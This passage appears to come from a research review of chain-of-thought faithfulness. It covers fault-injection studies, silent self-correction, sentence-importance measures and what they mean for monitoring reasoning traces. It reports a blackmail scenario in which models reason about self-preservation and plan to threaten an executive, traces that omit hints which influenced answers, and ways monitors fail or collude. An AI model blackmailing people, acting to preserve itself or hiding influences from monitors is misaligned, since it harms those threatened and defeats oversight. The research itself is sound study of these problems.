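The distinction between open and silent correction predates today's reasoning models. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B on four collections of arithmetic word problems. They took correct reasoning traces, changed one number by up to 3 in either direction, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each error would lead to a wrong answer if the model carried it through, which excludes most cases where the answer survives only because the error didn't affect it.

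Three annotators then sorted the recoveries. They called a recovery faithful if the model named the error, redid the calculation or stated the right value immediately after the wrong one. They called it unfaithful if the right value turned up later with no sign of where it came from, or if it followed incoherent text. The results on GSM8K were:

| Model | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
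| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 51.8% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.5% | 3.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 42.2% | 1.1% | 41.1% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus recovered at fairly similar rates, but the repair was visible in most of GPT-4's recoveries and almost none of Claude's.

Models recovered more often from bigger errors. When Yee and colleagues added 101 to a number instead of 1, recovery on GSM8K rose from 79.0% to 97.8% in GPT-4, from 67.7% to 89.7% in Claude 3 Opus, and from 31.7% to 79.3% in Llama-3. The additional recoveries were faithful in GPT-4 but all unfaithful in Claude.

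Adding typing errors by replacing ten letters in the text before the fault raised Claude's recovery rate from 69.5% to 98.6%, again almost entirely through unfaithful recoveries. The noise may have led the model to rely less on the trace and more on the question. If so, a clumsy edit can make steps look less important than they are.

The researchers also varied how much evidence the trace contained for the right value, this time testing only GPT-4. On GSM8K, the model recovered from 95.0% of errors in numbers that had already appeared correctly, and from 78.6% of errors in newly calculated numbers. When the same wrong value appeared twice, it recovered only 26.5% of the time. These results fit the idea that models often repair a fault by using a second copy of the information.

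Whether a model openly corrects a fault also depends on its instructions and on whether the fault appears in its own text or the user's. Asking Claude 3 Opus to look for and fix mistakes raised its faithful recoveries on GSM8K from 3.2% to 15.9%. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives an example of a model that corrects the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 in a user's message but not in its own reply. A model that doesn't correct a fault may therefore still be able to.

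Published rates of open and silent correction are hard to compare, because they depend on who does the labelling and what instructions they follow. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* used a language model to sort 15,336 continuations that hadn't followed the fault to a wrong answer. The model labelled 4.0% of them as silently bypassing the fault under one set of instructions and 89.2% under another. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed 97.4% of the time, but their agreed labels matched the paper's main ones only 76.0% of the time, mostly because the model had labelled corrections where they saw none. The label for continuations that did follow the fault was much more stable, with a match of 96.2%.

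### A wrong trace and a right answer

Many current models finish their reasoning and then write a separate reply to the user. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used this separation to look for silent correction. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B and three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the start of a reasoning trace, ending in an arithmetic error, and the tested model continued from there. The researchers then checked both the conclusion of the model's reasoning and its final reply against the correct answer.

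In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted error was 3 + 4 = 6. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model continued with 16 − 6 = 10 and got $20 for Janet's earnings. Its reply then used 3 + 4 = 7, which left 9 eggs and gave the correct answer of $18.

On GSM8K problems, the three R1 models gave a right reply after wrong reasoning in 55–78% of runs and explicitly corrected the error in their reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error in its reasoning 42.7% of the time and only in its reply 20.1% of the time.

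The researchers varied the set-up to test other explanations. The table gives the share of runs with wrong reasoning and a right reply:

| Set-up | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| Newly written problems | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 48.7% |
| Question hidden during the reply | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 12.1% |
| Reply has to begin "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% | 12.2% |
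| Reasoning stops right after the error | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |

The new problems had different numbers and answers, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. Hiding the question lowered the rates but left most of the effect, so the question can't be the only source of the right answer. The model could still solve the problem again from the trace, however, since the one about Janet's ducks still contained the 16 eggs, the sum 3 + 4 and the price of $2.

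Phan and colleagues call this behaviour hidden self-correction. "Hidden" here means that the model never mentions the mistake. The reply shows the corrected sum, so anyone who compares the reply with the reasoning can see that they disagree.

Such rescues are much rarer when the model makes the mistake itself. In ordinary GSM8K runs, R1-8B reasoned wrongly but replied correctly 1.9% of the time, and the other models did so at most 0.5% of the time. Those percentages are low partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. When it was wrong, the reply was still right in about 11% of runs for R1-8B and 9% for R1-32B, far below the rates for inserted errors. A model that can solve olympiad problems would hardly ever write 3 + 4 = 6 and can easily correct it, whereas its own mistakes tend to come from problems it finds difficult. Experiments with inserted errors therefore probably exaggerate how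 well models tolerate their own.

Phan and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They averaged the activations in correct replies that followed corrupted reasoning, then subtracted the average activations in correct replies that followed correct reasoning. The resulting "critique vector" corresponds to words such as "Wait", "but" and "wrongly" when translated into vocabulary. Adding it to Qwen3-4B's activations raised accuracy on problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%.

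The vector might represent corrupted text rather than its correction, since only one of the two sets of runs contained an error. To check, the researchers trained a classifier on the same contrast and applied it to corrupted runs that had ended in a wrong reply. It labelled 64–68% of them as recovered, compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that had recovered. A classifier that detected only recovery should have labelled almost none of the failures that way, so this one seems to respond partly to the corruption, though the researchers regard the lower figure as close to chance. A second classifier, trained only on corrupted runs, separated successes from failures well, which is better evidence that recovery has its own internal signature.

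A model can detect an error without being able to fix it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models made without injected faults. A simple classifier that read a small Qwen model's activations could distinguish traces with wrong answers from traces with right ones, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for the wrong traces, almost as high as the 4.87 for the right ones.

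The researchers tried to use this signal in four ways, and none worked. Steering the activations away from the error direction raised accuracy by four percentage points at best, and transplanting activations from correct traces into wrong ones reduced accuracy to zero in one setting. The classifier did fairly well after only the first step, often before the model had written any error, so it may partly be detecting that the problem is hard. Yuan and colleagues and Phan and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether a model's internal error signal can improve its answers. Much of the disagreement may come from the difference in faults, because a model can already correct an error inserted into an easy sum.

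Whether researchers find silent correction may also depend on where they look. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found no corrections without a stated recognition of the error. It checked for recognition in the step after the error and for correction in the step after that, so it would have missed a correct value that reappeared only in the final reply.

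### Statements that come back

The answer can also survive a fault because the model writes the deleted step again. The step then looks unnecessary, even though the model needed it both times.

Macar and colleagues measure this persistence with a score called resilience. They resample the trace from the chosen sentence and search the new text for the sentence closest to it in meaning. If the match is similar enough, they resample again from there, repeating this until the content no longer reappears. The score is the number of rounds the content survives.

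They then estimate a sentence's importance using only the rollouts in which its content never returned. Importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes without the content and the outcomes with it:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) ÷ Q(a)]

Here *P*(*a*) is the probability of outcome *a* without the content, *Q*(*a*) is its probability with the content, and the sum is over all outcomes. The divergence is zero if the content doesn't change the probabilities.

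They applied this to the blackmail scenario described earlier. They took 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes, each about equally likely, a divergence of that size would correspond to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing the executive and threatening to expose his affair, had more effect.

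Every kind of sentence had appeared about equally important under the simpler measure, which removes a sentence once and lets the model restate its content later. The difference appeared when the model was prevented from restating the content.

The method may explain part of the result for planning. Rollouts that never mention a plan to blackmail are probably ones where the model decided against it. Selecting these rollouts makes planning sentences look influential even if they only record a decision. A sentence that sets out a blackmail plan is also nearly the decision itself, much as a final line that states 76 is nearly the answer.

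The same selection makes the self-preservation result more convincing. If rollouts that didn't mention survival also tended not to include blackmail, the method would exaggerate the importance of mentioning survival, yet the measured importance was almost zero. Inserting self-preservation sentences also had close to no effect, whether they were handwritten or resampled. The researchers counted plans that stressed survival as self-preservation sentences, so the low score isn't a result of leaving those plans out.

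The models may still have acted to preserve themselves. The prompt states that the company will wipe the assistant, and instructs it to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. That information remains in the prompt however often the experimenter removes a sentence about survival, so the model could act on it without writing it down. Macar and colleagues report a null finding about the written statements, and they don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

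### What an unchanged answer supports

An unchanged answer always supports the narrow conclusion that the model could reach it, under that design, without the original wording of the step. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know how often a certain kind of error spreads.

The text after the fault can show more than the answer alone. If the model openly corrects the fault, it did not ignore the altered step. If the reasoning carries the error through to its conclusion and the reply is still right, the reply didn't follow from that conclusion. But neither result shows whether the model used the original step in the original run. It may have relied on 96 in that run and recalculated only because the fault changed 96 to 98.

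Before calling a step decorative, an experimenter has to rule out the other explanations for the unchanged answer, which can greatly reduce the number of candidates. Suppose that 80 of 100 faults leave the answer unchanged. Working through the arithmetic shows that 8 of the 80 could never have changed it. The model openly corrects another 12 and returns to the right value without comment in 30 more. Of the remaining 30, 15 do change the answer once the experimenter alters a second step or hides the question. That leaves 15 faults in steps that may be decorative, which is 16% of the 92 faults that could have had an effect, compared with the 80% found by counting every unchanged answer.

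Even the 15 are provisional, because some may have untested backups. Some of the 20 faults that changed the answer may also have been in unused steps, if those edits merely disrupted the model.

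## Which steps carry weight, and do the methods agree?

Calculations make up about a third of the sentences in a long mathematical trace. They rank as the most important sentences by some measures and among the least important by others. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues) shows this clearly because it applies several measures to the same 20 traces.

The traces came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems and picked ten problems it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one trace that ended in the right answer and one that didn't.

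GPT-4o then labelled every sentence by function. Calculations made up 32.7% of sentences, recalled facts 20.1%, plans 15.5% and expressions of uncertainty 14.0%. The last group included backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". The researchers ignored everything after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

### Four measures, one set of traces

The forced-answer measure makes the model answer early, 100 times just before a sentence and 100 times just after it, and compares the two sets of answers. Calculations shift the answers most, probably because a usable number often first appears in a calculation.

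Counterfactual importance lets the model finish its reasoning. The researchers run 100 rollouts from just after a sentence *S*, and 100 from just before it, in which the model writes some other sentence *T* at that point. Since *T* often repeats *S* in different words, they keep only the rollouts where the two differ in meaning. Software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a pair counts as different if its similarity is below 0.8, the median for all pairs. The formula is

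importance(*S*) = D( p(answer | *T* replaces *S*, *T* unlike *S*) ‖ p(answer | *S*) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. Suppose that 80% of rollouts with *S* answer 19, but only 40% of those with a different sentence do, and that all the others answer 20. The importance of *S* is then 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 0.38. A divergence is never negative, so unlike the advantage in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, it doesn't show whether the sentence made the original answer more or less likely.

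By this measure, plans and expressions of uncertainty matter most, while calculations and recalled facts matter less. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same ten problems.

One trace shows why the two measures disagree. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first gets 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of rollouts that reach 19 jumps. The conversion gives 419,430, which is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the number has 19 binary digits.

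Forced answers miss the importance of sentence 13 because the model has a plan at that point but no new number. Resampling gives little credit to the multiplications that follow because, as with advantage, a predictable step scores low even if the answer needs it.

The choice of problems may raise the scores for plans. If a model solves a problem about half the time, its choice of approach could well decide the result, whereas no single plan can matter much on a problem that the model always solves. The filter also leaves few rollouts for some calculations, and the paper warns that estimates based on fewer than ten are unreliable. That probably doesn't explain the low scores for calculations, though, because noise tends to increase divergence and so should have made them look more important.

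The other two measures use the model's internal computations. An attention head is a component that controls how much each earlier token contributes to the model's current computation, and this model has 1,920 of them. Some heads repeatedly attend to the same few earlier sentences. The researchers call these "receiver" heads and find them by calculating how sharply each head's attention peaks. Receiver heads attend most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations.

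Attention alone doesn't show that a sentence has an effect, so the researchers also switched heads off. With 512 receiver heads off, accuracy on a set of 32 problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7%. With 512 other heads off in the same layers, it fell to 37.3%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than most, but this gap appeared only after the researchers disabled more than a quarter of the model's attention heads. Switching off 128 heads from either group didn't change accuracy significantly. The experiment also tests the heads rather than the sentences they attend to.

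For attention suppression, the researchers block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how much the model's predictions change at each later token. Because the later text stays fixed, this estimates the direct effect of one sentence on another. In the base-16 trace, the method linked sentence 12, a plan to check the answer of 20, to sentence 66, the realisation that leading zeros don't count. But sentences are never blocked this way in normal use, so some of the measured change may come from how unusual the intervention is.

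### Do correlations of 0.2 show agreement?

The correlations in *Thought Anchors* concern the effect of a sentence *S* on later sentences, and none compares two measures of its effect on the answer. The resampling measure of the effect on a later sentence is the probability that this sentence, or one close to it in meaning, appears when the model keeps *S*, minus the probability that it appears when the model writes something different in place of *S*.

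| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling and receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Resampling and attention suppression | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Receiver heads and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

The agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, since resampling correlated positively with receiver heads in 18 of the 20 traces and with attention suppression in 19. But a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, about 17% of the sentences in the top tenth by one measure would also be in the top tenth by the other, compared with 10% by chance. This agreement is some evidence that the measures share a cause, but it is far too weak for one measure to replace another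 in judging a particular sentence.

*Thought Anchors* calls the correlations between resampling and suppression substantial, given that the two measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Both points are fair. If half the variation in the resampling scores were noise, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to an underlying correlation of about 0.28. But sampling noise can't explain why the correlation between receiver heads and suppression is only 0.19, since neither involves sampling once the trace exists. Some of the agreement may come from the steps' positions in the trace, which the paper acknowledges affect the receiver-head scores.

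The measures agree more about types of sentence than about individual sentences. Resampling and receiver heads both rank plans and expressions of uncertainty above calculations. They differ on self-checks, which receive a lot of attention but have relatively low counterfactual importance. This agreement about types may not extend beyond mathematics, because counterfactual importance barely differed between types of sentence in the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied.

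Another of their experiments suggests that sometimes no single sentence is decisive. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For 40 questions, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening sentences under the same question with the hint removed, and sampled 100 answers. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they pasted more of the trace, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider ("Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces), so a search for one decisive sentence would have missed most of its effect.

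Wei and colleagues compare the methods more directly. Each method ranks the earlier parts of a trace by their importance for a later part. They then delete the highest-ranked parts, up to 20% of the total, and measure how much less probable the later part becomes. A better ranking produces a larger drop. For a 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, their own method of removing one part at a time scored 217, and their adaptation of the sentence masking in *Thought Anchors* scored 182. The best ranking they got by asking a language model scored 154, and their attention-based shortcut scored at most 111.

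Removal performed best in almost every comparison across four models and five datasets, falling narrowly behind once, on logic puzzles. However, the evaluation favored it by also removing parts of the trace. The poor results for prompted rankings are more informative. GPT-OSS-120B, though much larger than the models that wrote the traces, was less accurate than a simple deletion test at identifying which parts mattered.

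Closely related methods give similar results. Nikankin and colleagues compared three ways of scoring steps from a model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small internal changes, and got core sets of similar size. This is only partial evidence that the methods agree, because sets of the same size can contain different steps.

### Tests against known dependencies

Two methods can agree and both be wrong, so it helps to test them on problems where the experimenter already knows what each step depends on. The PrOntoQA logic puzzles allow this because each comes with a proof that shows which premises every step needs.

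In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) replaces every occurrence of one word in a puzzle's premises with an invented word, then has GPT-4o solve the puzzle again. If "Every wumpus is a tumpus" becomes "Every wumpus is a zqtumpus", a step that concluded "Alex is a tumpus" should now conclude "Alex is a zqtumpus". Nakamura counts a step as depending on the premise if its conclusion changes, unless merely rewording the premise also changes it.

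The table gives the results for 50 puzzles. Precision is the share of reported dependencies that are in the proof, recall is the share of the proof's dependencies that the method finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word, compare the conclusions | 0.794 | 0.820 | 0.806 |
| String comparison | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Sample five answers, see which steps recur | 0.226 | 0.715 | 0.343 |

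Intervening is clearly better than resampling the same puzzle, which can show that a step is stable but not which premises it depends on. Analysing each conclusion adds little over comparing strings of text. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose output is more regular, string comparison was slightly better (0.874 against 0.872). Most of the false positives with GPT-4o came from random variation in its wording, even though Nakamura had set the model to minimise randomness.

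Nakamura also reports that 66% of the correctly solved puzzles contained a step that didn't respond to a premise it needed, and calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". The figure reflects a limitation of the test more than a flaw in GPT-4o's reasoning. All of these cases involve a premise that introduces an individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". If the test changes "wumpus" to "zqwumpus" everywhere, Alex is a zqwumpus and every zqwumpus is a tumpus, so Alex is still a tumpus. The conclusion shouldn't change, so the test can't detect that it depends on the premise. Nakamura acknowledges this limitation. The test found all 150 dependencies where the conclusion should change.

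An earlier version of the paper put the figure at 28%. It rose to 66% when Nakamura corrected how the software matched GPT-4o's steps to the proof. An older Claude model had commented on the altered puzzles instead of solving them, and this was initially treated as a finding about the model. But the software had sometimes broken the puzzles by adding the invented prefix several times in one premise and once in another. A separate correction to how the software altered the puzzles removed the finding.

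These results show that the method can recover dependencies when a model's steps follow the proof closely. But a proof shows what a conclusion requires, and a model could reach that conclusion in another way. The test also differs from injecting a fault into a trace, because it changes a premise in the question rather than something the model has written.

For ordinary reasoning there is no such proof to consult. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, have a language model read the trace and list which earlier steps support each later one. They then measure two kinds of dependence for every step:

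- supported dependence, which is how much the model's predictions for the step change when it receives the supporting steps as well as the question;
- extra dependence, which is how much the predictions change again when it receives all the other earlier steps.

Their measure of unfaithfulness is extra dependence as a share of total dependence. In the pen trace, the step 12 × 8 = 96 supports the step 96 − 20 = 76. If the model predicts the subtraction equally well from that supporting step alone, the extra dependence is zero.

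For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the extra share for the whole trace was about 18% on MATH, 20% on a harder mathematics set and 26% on questions that combine several facts. For the final answer alone, it was only 3–5%. The researchers then gave the model help and told it not to mention this in its reasoning. When the help was an answer that an expert had supposedly endorsed, the share for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on the harder set. When the help was an outline of the solution, the share for the whole trace rose instead, most clearly on the fact questions, from 26.0% to 32.8%. These results suggest that the measure responds to hidden influences roughly where it should, although some of the changes are small.

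The lists of supporting steps may contain errors, because the three language models that produced similar lists, with an agreement of 0.92 to 0.95, could share the same mistakes. The definition also requires a smallest sufficient set of supporting steps. Steps 3 and 4 of the pen trace both contain 76, so the list for the answer would include only one of them, and any reliance on the other would count as unfaithful. Dependence on unlisted steps can also come from harmless features of the text, such as notation the model has used since the first line.

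Liu and colleagues also removed the steps that didn't lead to the answer and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. This is one of the better cases of agreement between methods, because steps that looked irrelevant to a reader were also mostly unnecessary for answering. They may still have helped while the model was writing, since a dead end may have led it to a better approach.

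### Answers that bypass the trace

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, reach a much bleaker conclusion: that answers often depend very little on the trace at all. They call this causal bypass. Their test replaces the model's internal activations at the trace's tokens with activations from a run without a trace, and records how far the log probability of a reference answer falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the trace. With Δ for each fall, the index is

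index = (Δ trace − Δ control) ÷ (Δ trace + Δ control),

and they set it to zero if the control does more damage. An index of 1 means that only the trace matters, and an index of 0 is what they call bypass.

The main results come from testing Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on eight prompts. The two factual questions scored 0. The three arithmetic problems scored 0.08, 0 and 0.13, and the three logic problems scored 0.37, 0.56 and 0. These scores, from the paper's table, have a mean of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.56, but its text gives a mean of 0.17 and a maximum of 0.375. The paper also reports near-total bypass on two public question sets, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA.

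A low index doesn't necessarily mean that the model bypasses the trace, because the control tokens can include parts of the question that any sensible answer depends on. If replacing the trace and replacing those tokens each lower the log probability by 3, the index is 0 even though the answer depends heavily on the trace. Two of the prompts with low scores had large control effects, which the paper attributes to general fragility. Averaging over layers also hides effects. One arithmetic problem had an average index of 0.08, although the index reached its maximum of 1 in some layers.

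The reference answers are another weakness. Their log probabilities ranged from −12 to −25, so even the most likely one had a probability of about five in a million. The test therefore measures changes in the probability of text that the model would almost never write. The difference between factual questions and logic problems agrees with other studies, but eight prompts on a model this small can't support the claim that bypass is the dominant pattern in language models.

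### The methods side by side

| Method | Design | What it counts as weight | Where it finds most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | Stop after each sentence and demand an answer | An immediate shift in the answer | Calculations |
| Counterfactual importance | Replace a sentence with one that differs in meaning, then continue | A shift in the eventual answer | Plans, backtracking |
| Advantage | Compare rollouts from before and after a step | A change from what the model would probably have done anyway | Points where it could have gone another way |
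| True-Thinking Score | Alter a step with earlier steps intact, then with them altered | An immediate effect, including as a backup | A small minority of steps, more often late ones |
| Receiver heads | Record where certain heads attend | Attention from later sentences | Plans, backtracking, self-checks |
| Attention suppression | Block attention to one sentence | Direct change in the predictions for later text | Nearby or logically linked sentences |
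| Removing one part at a time | Delete it from a finished trace | A fall in the probability of the original text | Differs by model, mostly at the start and end |
| Word replacement | Rename a term in the premises and solve again | A changed conclusion | Steps that use the renamed term in their conclusion |
| Semantic support | Compare predictions from supporting steps and from all steps | Dependence that the stated reasoning explains, or doesn't | Mostly the supporting steps |
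| Activation replacement | Swap in activations from a run without a trace | More damage than at random tokens | Some logic problems |

Most of the conflicts in the last column follow from the previous two columns. A low resampling score is therefore weak evidence about whether a number in a trace was used, and someone trying to find where a model chose its approach should ignore forced answers.

### Do larger models rely less on their traces?

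Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that larger models usually depended less on their reasoning than smaller ones. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reports the opposite on a task where the correct content of every step is known.

The task puts the letters A to D in four numbered boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. The model writes the contents of all four boxes after each swap. Xin replaces one of these lines with a different arrangement and lets the model continue. If the model carries out the remaining swaps on the altered arrangement and gives the matching answer, it has followed the edit. Xin tested 25 models, and the table shows five of them:

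| Model | Own steps correct up to the edit | Followed the edit | Followed it, given correct own steps | Right after 24 swaps, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 43.5% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 72.5% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.2% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

This is strong evidence that capable models use their written steps on this task. Without written steps, none of these models did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps, so they had no other way to reach the answer. Further training after pretraining barely changed how often Qwen models with 4 billion or more parameters followed the edit.

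The evidence that smaller models rely on their steps *less* is much weaker. To follow an edit, a model must carry out every remaining swap correctly, and small models make mistakes. Across the 25 models, the correlation between following edits and getting the steps right was 0.99. Xin tries to separate reliance from accuracy by counting only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the edit, and following still increases with size. But that control doesn't cover the steps after the edit, where a small model that depends completely on the altered line might still make a mistake.

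The models' behaviour when they failed to follow an edit supports this reading. No model returned to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time, and capable models that didn't follow an edit mostly ended up with a different wrong arrangement. A model that was using a better source instead of the trace should have reached the right answer more often. A fairer comparison would measure how often each model finishes correctly from the same point with no edit, and divide by that rate.

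Task difficulty explains much of the conflict with the 2023 result. Lanham and colleagues gave all their models the same questions, many of which the larger model could answer without reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds a similar pattern in more recent models. On the exam questions in MMLU, a simple classifier could read the final answer from a 671-billion-parameter model's activations early in its reasoning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the classifier's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This suggests that the large model often needed the later steps less, though it doesn't prove that those steps were unused.

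Even in the box task, larger models were starting to solve the easiest problems without a trace. The Qwen3 models' accuracy without a trace on two-swap problems rose from 9% to 58% with size. Xin's largest model has 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a much larger model might manage four or more swaps without one. The size at which a trace stops being necessary probably depends on the task.

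In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of difficulty inside Qwen3-4B as it judged whether requests for music playlists were harmful or hateful. They inserted flawed steps halfway through its reasoning traces and tracked an internal signal related to safety. The disturbance lasted for several steps in "hard" cases and faded quickly in "easy" ones. But they defined a case as hard if inserted errors made the model perform much worse, so the result shows that changed answers come with lasting internal changes. It isn't independent evidence that harder questions make models rely more on their written reasoning.

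Models' ability to recover from a fault accounts for another part of the dispute. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that GPT-5.2 lost only 7% of its accuracy after a wrong calculation and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 3%, compared with an average of 18% for all the models. These models were solving word problems, where one line is enough to recalculate a wrong product from the question. In the box task, finding the true arrangement again means redoing every earlier swap, and the worked examples in Xin's prompt left no room for checking. Large models can therefore follow faults more often in the box task and less often in word problems without any difference in how much they normally use their steps.

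The kind of fault also matters. Xin's altered lines are always valid arrangements, so they look wrong only if the model compares them with the line before. On multiple-choice questions, a small model may prefer a particular letter whatever its trace contains. According to Xin, Bentham and colleagues' 2024 replication of the Lanham experiments corrected for this preference, and the small models then looked much less unfaithful. The corrected scores also rose and fell with accuracy.

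*Lie to Me* (2026) also compares models of different sizes, but it measures faithfulness by whether they acknowledge hints. Across 12 models, it finds almost no relationship between faithfulness rate and size (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. A model can depend on every step it writes and still leave out a hint, so this result neither supports nor contradicts Xin.

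An experiment to isolate the effect of model size would need models from one family and a separate set of questions for each, chosen so that all the models do equally badly without a trace. It would also need to put the same kinds of fault into each model's traces and count repairs separately from new mistakes. None of these studies has all of these controls. On present evidence, larger models need their traces for fewer questions, but they use them heavily on questions they can't answer without them.

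## What do the results mean for monitoring reasoning traces?

A monitor has to predict or detect a model's behaviour, whereas fault injection tests whether a step helped to cause the output. A step can be useful to a monitor without helping to cause the output, and vice versa. For example, sentences about self-preservation had almost no measured effect in the blackmail scenario, yet a company would want to know if its email assistant had written one.

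A trace can also affect the answer and still leave out another cause of it, such as the user's suggestion in the experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. This definition doesn't depend on what caused the actions. In practical settings, monitors that read the trace did better than monitors that saw only the actions. Longer traces were typically easier to monitor, even though padding a trace raises its percentage of decorative steps. A high percentage of decorative steps is therefore a poor reason to stop reading traces.

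Causal weight isn't enough for monitoring to work either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to succeed. Even if the trace reveals everything, monitoring can fail because the monitor is weak or colludes with the model.

### When a task requires written reasoning

The best argument for trusting traces is that a model can compute only so much without writing. If a harmful act takes more reasoning than that, the model has to write some of it down, where a monitor can read it. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They pointed out that earlier monitoring failures came from tasks the model could do without a trace, so the trace may only have justified an answer the model already had.

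*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which describes monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity", also distinguishes tasks that need a trace from tasks that don't. Xin's box-swapping results support the paper's premise, since capable models nearly always followed an altered line when they had no other way to reach the answer.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the few earlier experiments where the trace was demonstrably necessary found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability. But they found cases where a model needed its trace to reach an answer and the trace still left out something that had influenced the answer.

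In one task, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis. If *p*₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and *p*₀ the share without it, then

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁

is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that the fact influenced. They divided the share of correct responses whose traces used the fact by *R*, and capped the result at 1. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, so *R* is 0.2. If 5% of its correct traces use the fact in their reasoning, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.2 = 0.25.

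The researchers kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a trace, to exclude answers it had already reached internally. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. Both scores were close to zero because the traces almost never used either fact. Some traces restated the facts at the start, but that didn't count as using them.

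The model might have reasoned in the trace without using the patient's sex, then taken it into account just before answering. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the fact and found the earliest point at which the model had settled on its answer. They then added the fact to the question, kept the model's internal state for the trace fixed, and measured how much the answer changed. This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore passed through the reasoning, perhaps by biasing many small choices, as the professor's hint did in the experiment by Macar and colleagues.

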